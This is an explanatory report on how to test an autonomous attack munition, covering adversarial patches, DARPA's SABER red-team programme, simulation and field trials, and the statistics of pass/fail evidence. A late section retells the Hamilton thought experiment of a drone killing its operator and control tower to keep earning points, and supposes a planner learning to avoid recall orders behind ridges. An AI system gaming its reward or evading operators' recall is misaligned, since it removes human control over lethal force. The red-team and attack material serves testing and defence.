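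When the distance to a tank doubles, the tank covers a quarter as many pixels in the image. This blurs any adversarial patch on the tank, but it also makes the tank harder to recognise. Both become clearer as the munition flies closer. A patch that does nothing at one kilometre may begin to work at 100 metres, just before the munition commits to its dive, so a red team has to test along the whole approach.

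Viewing angle matters because most patches are flat. From 30 degrees above the horizon, a patch on a roof appears half as tall as from directly overhead, and from 10 degrees about a sixth as tall. Du and colleagues prepared their patterns for rotations of up to 20 degrees within the picture but not for a shift from an overhead to a low view, so their results do not show how quickly the effect fades as a weapon descends.

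All three experiments attacked ordinary colour cameras. A printed pattern changes a vehicle's colours but does little to the heat from its engine, so a thermal camera should be much harder to fool this way, though none of the experiments measured this. The weak attacker's wet tarpaulin might work better than an elaborate patch because it changes both the colour and the heat.

### From the 2023 study to SABER

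In 2023 the National Academies committee judged that existing research provided little evidence about attacks in war. Most researchers assumed that the attacker had unimpeded access to the recognition model, which the committee thought unlikely given the Air Force's usual protections. That judgment is more plausible for a computer on a guarded base than for a munition that may land unexploded in enemy territory. The committee also acknowledged that attackers could design an attack on a model they can obtain and use it against one they can't.

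Researchers also measured their results on standard image sets, which the committee considered inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. It recommended that the Air Force simulate both known and new attacks, and measure how much ordinary performance a system loses when it is made more robust. It also recommended that red teams and testers work closely together, so that testers could check systems against the threats the red teams had uncovered.

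The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, invited bids in March 2025 for a programme to build such a red team. On its *SABER* programme page, the agency says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown, which does not mean they are small. In the outdoor experiment with three cars, nobody tried to protect the detector, and the experiment's designers knew everything about it.

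Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, considers the usual focus on the recognition model too narrow. His slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight places where an enemy could attack, including the surroundings from which training data come, the sensors, the stored data, the model itself and the feed that carries pictures to it. Patches and hidden triggers in the field account for only one of these. The red team is to combine physical objects with hacking and electronic warfare, but the combined attack must affect the AI, so disabling a radio does not count.

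The programme is to last two years. Bastian describes four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against a self-driving ground vehicle, nine against a drone and a final period for writing up the lessons in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The red team tries to slow the ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain and to make the drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone uses AI to carry on when jamming cuts off its operator. Of the two sets of exercises, those against the drone are more like a test of the example munition.

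Each series includes four experiments, and Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

> R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. T and C are the time and the cost of preparing the attack, both converted to a common scale, and the three θ (theta) weights add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. If an attack cuts the speed from 20 to 5 km/h, P is 0.25. If T is 0.5, C is 0.25 and the weights are equal, R is then 3. The red team is supposed to score 40% above its starting level by the fourth experiment.

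The formula rightly gives higher scores to attacks that take little time or money, since an enemy is more likely to use them. But a single score can hide what an army needs to know. An attack that hardly slows the vehicle (P = 0.9) but takes almost no time or money (T and C both 0.05) also scores 3. An army would want all three parts reported separately, as it would for the munition. R also reflects the red team's skill, and a high score against one vehicle does not show how the next will perform.

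DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, addresses some gaps in the published research. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, and its exercises will include poisoned data. It will work with four levels of access to the system, from full knowledge to almost none, which should show how much a captured copy helps an attacker. Improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, but the red team will share its findings with the people who run the vehicles.

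SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the schedule runs from the February award, the ground-vehicle exercises began around June 2026 and the drone exercises will follow in 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. Outsiders may never see many of them, because the exercises require a secret clearance and researchers need the agency's approval to publish.

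### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The most direct defence is adversarial training. Engineers attack their own recogniser, add the pictures that fooled it to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it. They can repeat this many times. The National Academies committee found that such defences work against known attacks but not new ones, and that a more robust recogniser often performs worse on ordinary pictures. Too much of this training might let an enemy with limited access work out which attacks the engineers had prepared for.

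Adding a sensor makes some attacks harder and others easier, depending on how the planner combines the sensors. Suppose a disguise fools the munition's daylight camera on half of approaches and, independently, its thermal camera on a fifth. The table applies these invented rates to disguises that hide a tank and to disguises that make a lorry look like one.

| When the planner attacks | Disguised tank escapes | Disguised lorry draws an attack |
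|---|---|---|
| The daylight camera reports a tank | 50% | 50% |
| Both cameras report a tank | 60% | 10% |
| Either camera reports a tank | 10% | 60% |

If the army cares most about protecting civilians, it will require both cameras to agree and accept that more tanks will escape. The gain in safety will probably be smaller than in the table, because a capable attacker will look for disguises that fool both cameras at once.

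Input checks look for signs of manipulation before the planner relies on a score. One kind finds and removes suspicious patches. Another compares successive video frames, since a patch that works in single frames may still cause unusual jumps between them. Woo and Lee recommend research on both but cite work by Zheng and colleagues showing that a check can locate patches accurately without protecting the detector well.

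Other methods guarantee mathematically that no change within an area of limited size can alter the recogniser's answer. The committee considered them promising, although they tended to slow the recogniser down and make it less accurate. A guarantee against a patch on a tank's roof would not apply to a larger change, such as a tarpaulin over the whole tank.

After adding any defence, testers need to attack the system again with a red team that knows how the defence works. In the formula, an input check becomes part of f. An attacker who knows about the check solves the same problem as before, but now looks for a pattern that gets past both the recogniser and the check. If the testers only retry their old patches, they learn that those patches no longer work, but not how hard it is to design a new one.

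*ARMOR* (2026) proposes a defence for a detector that finds cars from above, and makes this distinction in its tests. One attacker knows nothing about the defence and hopes that a general patch will defeat it. The other has the retrained detector and knows the method behind it, so he can design a patch against the defence itself. The munition's strong attacker, who has captured its software, would soon be in the second attacker's position.

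A defence can also rest on a wrong assumption about what attackers need. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted a simulated attacker to the colours of a real printer, the patches became more effective against three of the six segmentation models that recognise a fixed set of classes. Using three inks or 32 made no consistent difference. An engineer who assumed that patches need many bright colours might therefore write a check that misses effective ones.

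### A result for the example munition

Suppose a red team with the strong attacker's capabilities tries to make the munition's recogniser mistake a civilian lorry for an armoured vehicle. The team flies the recogniser past the lorry 20 times at each outdoor stage. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Added time and cost | Lorry flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into 20 pictures | 2 days, $5,000 | 14 of 20 |
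| Same pattern, printed and outdoors | 2 days, $20,000 | 5 of 20 |
| Same pattern after adversarial training | None | 0 of 20 |
| New pattern from a team that knows about the training | 4 days, $30,000 | 3 of 20 |

The five outdoor successes prove that the weakness exists, and the time and cost show who could exploit it. The first working pattern cost $25,000, far more than the weak attacker's $200 per vehicle, but the strong attacker can easily afford that, and a second copy costs little more than the printing. Retraining stopped the first pattern but did not remove the weakness, because a team that knew about the retraining needed only four more days to find another. The army has also learned nothing about patterns that the team did not try.

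The army's limit for this attacker was 1 wrongful dive in 10 attempts, and the last pattern fooled the recogniser in 3 of 20 attempts. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the weapon might not have dived each time the recogniser flagged the lorry, because the planner could still have rejected it on a second look.

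## Testing the whole weapon in simulation and in the field

The munition's recogniser misidentified the patterned lorry in 3 of 20 attempts. The planner, the battery and navigation also affect whether the munition would have dived on the lorry, so testers have to run all the parts together.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Engineers who design one part of a weapon have to make assumptions about the others. Suppose the planner requires two looks at a vehicle from different angles and averages the two scores. The munition's estimate of its own position may be a few metres out, so the planner's designers assume that any vehicle within 25 metres of the first sighting is the same one. The recogniser passes its tests by scoring tanks high and lorries low, and navigation passes by staying accurate to within 10 metres. If the first vehicle drives off between looks and another takes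 its place, the munition can still mistake the second vehicle for the first. Tests of the separate parts would not reveal this, because each part meets its specification.

Two accidents with uncrewed US Navy boats in the summer of 2025 seem to have had causes of this kind. During a test off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

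A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one anonymous source. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels. The pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault, and the company says it stands behind its product's safety. No enemy interfered in either accident, so these were ordinary failures of an unfinished system.

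### From simulation to live flights

Testing the whole munition starts with running its software in a simulated square, where a crash does no damage. The Department of Defense recommends running the real system's exact software in a government-owned simulator, so that the developer does not evaluate its own work. The army may have to negotiate the right to do this in the contract, because manufacturers often treat the software as their property.

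Next, engineers put the munition's real computer on a bench and feed it simulated camera pictures and positioning signals. This hardware-in-the-loop testing shows whether the computer produces results in time. Suppose the recogniser takes 0.05 seconds per picture on a powerful desktop computer but 0.4 seconds on the munition's small processor. A munition diving at 50 metres per second would then travel 20 metres between results, compared with 2.5 metres at the desktop's speed.

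Live flights can begin with a substitute aircraft, such as a reusable drone, that carries the munition's software. The drone could fly the munition's final approach 50 times, pulling up at the end, whereas each real munition destroys itself. The last stage is a live trial against an opposing force, a unit that plays the enemy and chooses its own tactics.

Testers can also mix simulated and real elements. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that a team of more than 100 people linked live troops with human-operated simulators and computer-generated forces at an Army exercise in July 2026. Similarly, testers could fly the munition's software over an empty range while a computer adds buses to its camera picture. They would learn whether it dives on a crowded road, with nobody actually on the road.

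### Searching for failures automatically

Most random simulated sorties are uneventful, so testers want a way to find the dangerous ones. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) presents one for self-driving cars, a framework that tests the car's whole control loop, including its neural networks, in a virtual world.

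Testers can use covering arrays, which are short lists of scenarios in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, such as low sun together with a moving tank. Thirteen factors with five settings each produce 1.2 billion combinations but only 1,950 pairs of settings, and fewer than 100 well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair. Such a list may still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

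The other method, falsification, treats a requirement as a claim to disprove. Suppose the army has adopted the rule against attacks within 50 metres of a civilian vehicle. A simple search for violations has four steps.

1. The testers define a score for closeness to failure. Here it is the distance in metres between the point of impact and the nearest civilian vehicle, minus 50. Any score below zero breaks the rule, and −50 is a direct hit on a civilian vehicle. A sortie without an attack counts as safe.
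2. They generate 200 random scenarios within the operating envelope. They vary the sun, the wind, the route and speed of each vehicle, and the error in the munition's position.
3. They run the scenarios and keep the 20 with the lowest scores.
4. They make ten slightly altered copies of each, for example with a lorry arriving a few seconds earlier, and run those. They repeat this until they find a failure or run out of time.

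The table shows an invented search.

| Round | Worst scenario | Nearest civilian vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The munition hits a parked tank while a lorry passes on a distant road | 310 m | 260 |
| 2 | The lorry uses a nearer track | 120 m | 70 |
| 3 | The lorry is driving towards the tank at the moment of impact | 56 m | 6 |
| 4 | The tank drives off between the two looks and the lorry stops near where it stood | 0 m | −50 |

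In round 4 the recogniser gives the tank a score of 0.96. While the munition circles for 20 seconds to get a second angle, the tank drives into a wood and the lorry stops 15 metres from where the tank stood. The recogniser gives the lorry 0.46, but the planner treats the two vehicles as one and averages the scores to 0.71. This is above its cut-off of 0.70, so it orders the dive. The 50-metre rule does not protect the lorry, because the planner has classed it as the target. The engineers could require each look to reach the cut-off separately, but that change might cause other failures, so they would have to repeat the search.

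The four rounds took 800 simulated sorties, or 400 hours if each lasts the full 30 minutes. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time would finish in four hours, but the Department of Defense warns that some autonomy software works properly only in real time, in which case testers need more computers. If the failure occurred in 1 of every 10,000 random scenarios, 800 random sorties would have had only about an 8% chance of finding it. Like a red team's successes, the result of the four rounds does not show how often the failure would happen in use.

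A badly chosen scoring method can ruin a search. If the testers had recorded only whether the munition broke the rule, every scenario in the first three rounds would have scored the same, and they would not have known which to keep. A search can also narrow to one kind of failure and miss a worse one, so it helps to add new random scenarios in each round. The testers also have to rule out impossible scenarios, such as a lorry crossing a ploughed field at 150 km/h.

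Researchers on self-driving cars still draw on this work. *SafePlanner* (2026), a paper on the safety of planning software in automated driving systems, cites it. Public military examples are harder to find. The Department of Defense recommends the paper by Tuncali and colleagues to its own testers, along with the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Mullins and colleagues described in a 2017 article on test tools for uncrewed vehicles. The department lists that tool under boundary testing, a related kind of search for conditions in which a small change makes a large difference. For the munition, a lorry 24 metres from the first sighting may be in danger when one at 26 metres is safe. The department suggests using such boundaries to choose real-world tests, but its guidebook does not report how well the tool has worked on a combat drone.

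### Checking the simulator against reality

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. A simulator may leave out the glare from a wet road or the way a driver reacts to the sound of a drone. Adding detail slows the simulator, so testers have to choose between a faithful simulation and a large number of runs. The Department of Defense says that good data for building simulators are scarce and that testers may rely too much on the results.

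The gap can mislead engineers in both directions. The munition may fail only in the simulator because the simulated lorries look unusually like tanks, and engineers may then spend months on a fault that the real munition does not have. Worse, the simulator may hide a real fault.

Testers check the simulator by recording its prediction for a scenario and then flying that scenario. Suppose it predicts that on a hot afternoon the recogniser will first flag a tank at an average of 900 metres, but in ten live flights the average is 600 metres. At 40 metres per second, the munition has 7.5 seconds less than predicted to check its target. The engineers suspect that the hot ground hides the tank from the thermal camera, and they add this effect to the simulator. They then need new flights, preferably on another day, because a simulator adjusted to fit the first ten will match them even if the explanation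 is wrong. They must also rerun the failure search, because the corrected simulator may have different worst cases.

Live flights can also confirm a failure the search has found. For round 4, the testers need a tank, an empty remote-controlled lorry and a reusable drone running the munition's software. If the drone starts to dive at the lorry, the flight has confirmed the failure.

### Live trials against an opposing force

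Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms had no access to test areas where they could refine their drones in field conditions, and that a Pentagon unit wanted to change this.

On a suitable range, the red team can jam the munition's data link. Jamming blocks a recall order but doesn't stop the munition from attacking, so the testers send a recall during the jamming and record what the munition does. They can judge the result only if the army has already decided whether a munition that loses its link should carry on, land or destroy itself.

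False navigation signals can be harder to notice than jamming, because the munition still appears to have a valid position. If the red team shifts the reported position by 2 metres per second, the munition is 2.4 kilometres off course after 20 minutes. It may then be outside its square while its navigation system shows it inside. Broadcasting false signals could endanger other aircraft, so testers may prefer to feed the signals to the munition's receiver by cable.

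Network intruders might change the square's coordinates before launch or replace the recogniser's software. In tests of the US Army's new command network, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined the application while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). One alarm does not show how many intrusions the monitor would miss, but a red team can measure this by planting a known number.

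The red team can also try to mislead the operators, for example with a false report that might lead them to draw the square around a refugee column. To test whether crews trust the weapon too much, the testers can order a launch over a town, which is outside the operating envelope, and count how many crews go ahead because they expect the munition to pick out the right targets.

Heat and dust can produce the same symptoms as an attack. To tell the causes apart, testers need flights with and without the attack under otherwise similar conditions. Suppose the munition loses its link in 6 of 20 flights with the jammer off and in 13 of 20 with it on. About 6 of those 13 losses would probably have happened anyway, so blaming the jammer for all 13 would overstate its effect. The testers should also mix the two kinds of flight through the day. If they jam only in the afternoon, they may mistake the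 effect of the heat for that of the jammer.

To trace a failure to its cause, testers need more than the recogniser's scores, the munition's position estimates and the planner's decisions. The Department of Defense wants instruments inside the autonomous software that also log the sensor readings and the system's internal picture of its surroundings, so that engineers can tell a coding error from a lack of training data or a broken sensor. The testers also need the true position of every vehicle, the times of the red team's jamming and the operators' orders.

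Before the first flight, the testers write down the conditions for stopping a trial. They might stop it when the munition nears the edge of the range, when a person enters the danger area or when the munition does something nobody on the team can explain. The order to stop should travel over a separate radio link that the red team is not allowed to jam. If several machines are on the range and one stops responding, the others should halt, a rule that might have prevented the collision off California.

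Stopping an autonomous system can also be dangerous. According to the Department of Defense, the experts who examined the neural-network aircraft before its flight tests found that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a human might not be safe.

Test results should also include stopped flights. If testers halt 4 of 40 sorties because the munition is about to leave the range and then omit those 4, the reported failure rate falls from 10% to zero.

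### Heat, ridges and jammers at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the US Army tested drones, AI-enabled software and communications equipment at Fort Irwin, its training centre in the Mojave Desert. About 9,700 soldiers took part in a ten-day simulated battle against an American unit that played China's army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reported during the exercise that the Army expected the results to affect what it buys.

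The temperature rose to almost 43°C. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), another summary of the article, reports that servers overheated, batteries ran flat and would not recharge, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. The heat forced down an Anduril drone that should have kept circling. Its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said a gust could drive it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges. Soldiers waited a long time for another company's drone to charge and then needed ten more minutes to launch it, while Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone of similar size in less than a minute.

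All of these were ordinary reliability failures. The soldiers told DefenseScoop that the opposing force also used jammers, which disrupted the drones' video until the soldiers flew them above the jammers' range (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). Flying higher might also help the example munition, but its recogniser would then get less detailed images.

The exercise was a weak test of autonomy. The drones were not fully autonomous and had no AI to help their operators, and soldiers used at most half of the maximum flight time, according to Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, which relies on the same Wall Street Journal article. DefenseScoop reported that some drones tracked targets automatically or flew home after losing their link, but that soldiers identified the targets and decided which to strike. It also reported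 that the flights were short because the soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and chose many short flights over a few long ones. The exercise therefore tested the aircraft, the radio links and the soldiers, but provided almost no evidence about how often a weapon that chose its own targets would pick the wrong one.

The causes of some problems are still disputed. The Army kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them, as in war. One soldier reported that a Teledyne drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. A Teledyne spokesman called the delay "suspect" and said the operators had received very little training. Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints with digital logs but concentrated on the command network, which military leaders judged effective, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials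 up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

Drones have had both better and worse results at the same base. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that in June 2026 a platoon with Switchblade 600 attack drones destroyed 60 of the opposing force's vehicles in the first two days of a training battle. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of launches and the number of attacks on the wrong vehicle. In September 2025 an officer wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four, according to DroneXL (2026).

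### The reply that tests exist to find failures

Army officials see the failures in the Mojave as a reason to hold such exercises. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said the event let the Army check companies' claims about their products, according to Sky News Arabia. Anduril acknowledged the overheating and told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to the drone's hardware, software and operating procedures.

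The reply is sound but incomplete. A drone that overheats in California does the Army much less harm than one that overheats in a war, but somebody has to act on the results. Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) reports that when the same series of exercises was held in the Arizona desert in 2020, the temperature reached 49°C and aircraft tyres burst on the runway. The equipment was different in July 2026, but the Army should not have needed another exercise to learn that its electronics must survive a desert summer. According to 凤凰网, Hegseth has also told the Pentagon to buy products that are good enough instead of waiting for technical perfection. That leaves less time for repairs between a failed trial and fielding.

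A similar argument followed a Guardian report on 1 June 2023 that a drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator. The failure never happened. The report was based on an account by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led the service's AI testing. He said the drone earned points for destroying air defences, but the operator could forbid an attack, so the drone killed the operator to keep earning points. When its designers told it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's orders.

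An Air Force spokeswoman denied that anyone had run such a simulation. Hamilton then said he had described a thought experiment, and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) argues that even a real result of this kind would have been a reason to repair the drone rather than abandon autonomous weapons. Wood, a philosopher who studies the ethics of war, fears that public outrage at every failed test will teach developers to hide their failures. He also accepts that a military should scrap a project if it can neither remove a fault nor adequately reduce the risk.

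The story was invented, but it describes a familiar problem in which a system earns points for something other than what its designers want. Suppose the drone earned 10 points for each site destroyed, and the operator forbade four of eight attacks. Obeying would earn 40 points, while killing the operator and attacking all eight sites would earn 80. A penalty of 100 points for killing the operator would lower that total to −20, but destroying the control tower would still earn 80. Adding more penalties would leave the same problem, because designers can only penalize behavior they have thought of.

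The munition's planner could develop a milder form of the same fault. If it learned in simulation by earning points for destroyed tanks, every recall order would have reduced the points it earned. Training might then favour routes behind ridges, where a recall cannot reach the munition, even though no one intended this. Testers can send recalls at random moments, measure how long the munition takes to turn back, and use that delay as the score in an automated search. They have to base the score on the army's rules rather than the training points, because a munition that missed its recall behind a ridge and then destroyed a tank would have performed perfectly by the training points.

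## What passing or failing the test proves

The testers now fly the munition on 299 sorties, drawing the weather, the traffic and the positions of the tanks for each one at random from the operating envelope. A single dive on a combine harvester would prove that the munition can attack one, however many later sorties go well. If all 299 go well, the testers have evidence that wrongful engagements are rare in conditions like the ones they sampled, but not proof that they will never happen.

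A failure still leaves the rate of wrongful engagements very uncertain. One in 299 random sorties is compatible with a true rate as low as 0.02% or as high as 1.6%, with 95% confidence in each limit. That one failure disproves a claim that the munition never attacks civilian vehicles, but it neither proves nor disproves the army's claim that it does so in fewer than 1 sortie in 100.

### How many clean sorties a claim needs

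Let p be the true chance that a sortie ends in a wrongful engagement. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and if the sorties are independent, the chance that all n of them stay clean is (1 − p)^n. The army wants a munition at or above its limit to pass no more than 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the division gives 298.1, so the testers need 299 clean sorties. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives almost the same answers. Reliability engineers used this formula before *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied it to self-driving cars and found that companies would need decades of test driving.

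A good munition can fail such a test by bad luck. If its true rate is 0.1%, ten times better than the army demands, it still has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful engagement in 299 sorties. The army can reduce that risk by allowing one failure, in which case the chance of passing becomes

> (1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, a test that allows one failure needs 473 sorties to reduce to 5% the chance that a munition at that limit passes. A test that allows no failures needs 299. The extra 174 sorties raise the chance that a good munition, with a failure rate of 0.1%, passes from 74% to 92%.

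The army has to choose between the two rules before the first flight. If it plans for 299 sorties, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473, a munition with a true failure rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%.

The chance that a munition meets the claim can be well below 95% even after it passes a test at "95% confidence". Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which 90 have a true rate of 1% and 10 have a rate of 0.1%. Between four and five of the bad designs and about seven of the good ones will fly 299 clean sorties, so more than a third of the designs that pass don't meet the claim. This happens because most of the submitted designs were bad, the same base-rate effect that caused the recogniser's false alarms.

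The formula also fails if the sorties are not independent. For example, haze that confuses the munition might cover the range on 1 day in 20, and every sortie on those days might end in a wrongful engagement. The true rate of wrongful engagements would then be 5%, but a campaign of 30 sorties a day for ten days would have a 60% chance of encountering no haze, in which case the munition would pass. Because sorties on the same day share the same conditions, the 300 sorties can provide little more evidence about that rate than ten sorties flown on separate days.

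Testers also cannot infer how a weapon will behave in conditions that fall between the ones they tested. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, learned systems often change their behaviour chaotically when the input changes slightly, and no theory exists for predicting the result between two tested points. A munition that behaves well with the sun at 10 and 20 degrees may behave badly at 15. Testing a random sample of conditions avoids this problem because it supports a claim only about average performance across all conditions, but that average can conceal a small range of conditions in which the munition always fails.

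### What the campaigns would cost

The munition is invented, but LUCAS, a real American one-way attack drone based on Iran's Shahed, gives an idea of the price. FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* gives a price of $10,000 to $55,000, citing a Pentagon fact sheet of 12 March 2026, and NDTV's *US Suicide Drone LUCAS, Like Iran's Shaheds, Has These Unique Qualities* puts it at about $35,000. The table assumes that every sortie uses up one drone.

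| Claim | Failures allowed | Sorties | At $10,000 | At $35,000 | At $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0 | 299 | $3.0 million | $10.5 million | $16.4 million |
| Below 1% | 1 | 473 | $4.7 million | $16.6 million | $26.0 million |
| Below 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | $30.0 million | $104.8 million | $164.7 million |

These figures exclude the cost of the test range, staff and target vehicles, but the price of the drones does not justify skipping the smallest campaign. At $35,000 each, 299 drones cost about as much as two Patriot interceptor missiles, which FlightGlobal prices at $4 million to $7 million apiece.

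The 0.1% claim is harder to support. The 2,995 sorties would take about 1,500 hours if flown one at a time for 30 minutes each. Five manufacturers are each to build about 300 drones a month, according to Jacobs in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, so the sorties would also use up two months of planned production. A claim of 0.01% would need 29,956 clean sorties and more than $1 billion worth of drones. Testing with a reusable drone or a well-checked simulator would be cheaper.

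Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many munitions the army uses. Jacobs reports that the Marine Corps placed an early order for around 6,000 LUCAS drones. If an army fired 6,000 munitions that only just met the 1% claim, it should expect nearly 60 wrongful engagements.

### Why an enemy breaks this reasoning

The munition's overall failure rate is an average over all the conditions it meets:

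> overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

To calculate a weapon's overall rate of wrongful engagements per sortie, multiply the chance of one in each condition by the share of sorties that take place in that condition, then add the results. Random trials estimate this rate for the shares that the testers sampled. An enemy can change those shares, but not the weapon's chance of a wrongful engagement in a given condition.

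In the simulated search, the munition dived on a lorry that had stopped where a tank stood moments before. If traffic produces that situation by chance on 1 sortie in 1,000, and the munition fails every time, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate. Random trials will probably miss the problem.

| How often the condition occurs by chance | Chance of meeting it in 299 sorties | Chance of meeting it in 2,995 sorties |
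|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% |

An enemy who discovers the weakness can order his tank crews to drive off whenever they hear a drone and leave a lorry in their place. If he manages this on half of all sorties, the rate of wrongful engagements rises from 0.1% to 50%. Each such attack spares the tank and probably kills the lorry's driver, and the enemy may also get film of it to broadcast. The testers' figure, though correct for the traffic they sampled, does not apply to traffic that an enemy has arranged.

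An enemy can exploit a rare weakness only if he notices it, can create or wait for the conditions that trigger it, and has some use for the result. A cracked solder joint in one munition out of 1,000 will cause accidents at the same rate whatever he does. If a weapon fails when the sun is low, however, he can wait until evening to move his tanks.

### What a fix does to the earlier evidence

After a failure, engineers repair the munition and testers fly it again, but the new flights test a different weapon. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that the inference from accident-free operation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining a neural network changes its correct behaviour as well as its errors, because the same parameters help it recognise every kind of vehicle.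 A network that has learned to ignore a painted lorry may have begun to mistake a combine harvester for a tank. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming becomes performative unless somebody tracks the findings, repairs the faults and checks that the repairs add no new ones.

Testers can also fool themselves by repeating a campaign until one produces no failures. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of flying 299 clean sorties. If the army allows five such campaigns and the engineers' repairs achieve nothing, the chance that at least one will be clean is 22%. Each campaign would need 459 clean sorties to keep the total risk near 5%. The army should therefore report how many campaigns preceded the one that passed. Deleting a failure from the count because the engineers have since repaired it is even worse, because doing so can make any record look clean.

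Small retests of a single repair prove little. In the invented trials with the patterned lorry, the retrained recogniser flagged the old pattern in 0 of 20 attempts. That supports a true rate below 14%, but showing that the old pattern now meets the limit of 1 in 10 would take 29 attempts with no flags. The new pattern succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts, which does not show that it exceeds the limit, because a pattern with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10 would do at least as well in about a third of such trials.

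Some test results remain valid after an update. If engineers change only the data link's encryption, and can show that the recogniser and planner are identical to the old ones and run at the same speed, the earlier results for those two parts still hold. Testers need to repeat only the tests that involve the link. Engineers can more easily show that an update left other parts unaffected when critical software is kept separate from the rest, a practice called code isolation, which the Department of Defense recommends.

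When the recogniser has changed, testers can run the new version on recordings from the old flights. This shows whether its scores have become worse without new flights, but only up to the point where the new version would have made a different decision. If it would have turned left for a second look where the old version flew straight on, no recording exists of what it would have seen next.

Failures from earlier tests stay useful longer than successes. If an old disguise fools a new version, that version has the weakness. If none of the old disguises works, the testers know that the new version resists them, but they can't add its sorties to the 299 that an earlier version flew.

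### When the red team finds nothing

No sample size formula applies to a red team's search, because the team doesn't choose its attacks at random. The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose that experts put the chance of a usable weakness at 50% before the exercise begins. Probability theory then gives these results for a team that comes back empty-handed:

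| Team's chance of finding the weakness if it exists | Chance that it exists after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A weak team's test adds little evidence about the weapon. The first column is a guess, though the army can improve it by looking at what the team had to work with.

The simplest thing to check is how much time the testers had. Ten days of testing can show how the weapon holds up against an attacker with ten days, but the strong attacker in the threat model has three months. The testers' access matters as much. If they never saw the recogniser's software, they have tested the munition against the weak attacker but not against an enemy with a captured copy.

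The team's skill is harder to judge from outside. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most employees who red-team AI for companies know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that real attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. A team of mathematicians might spend ten days testing printed patterns without asking how local farmers cover their machinery in the rain. To measure skill directly, the army can plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the munition's software without telling the team. If the team finds only three, its failure to find other weaknesses is poor evidence that there are none. Finding nine would be encouraging, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones.

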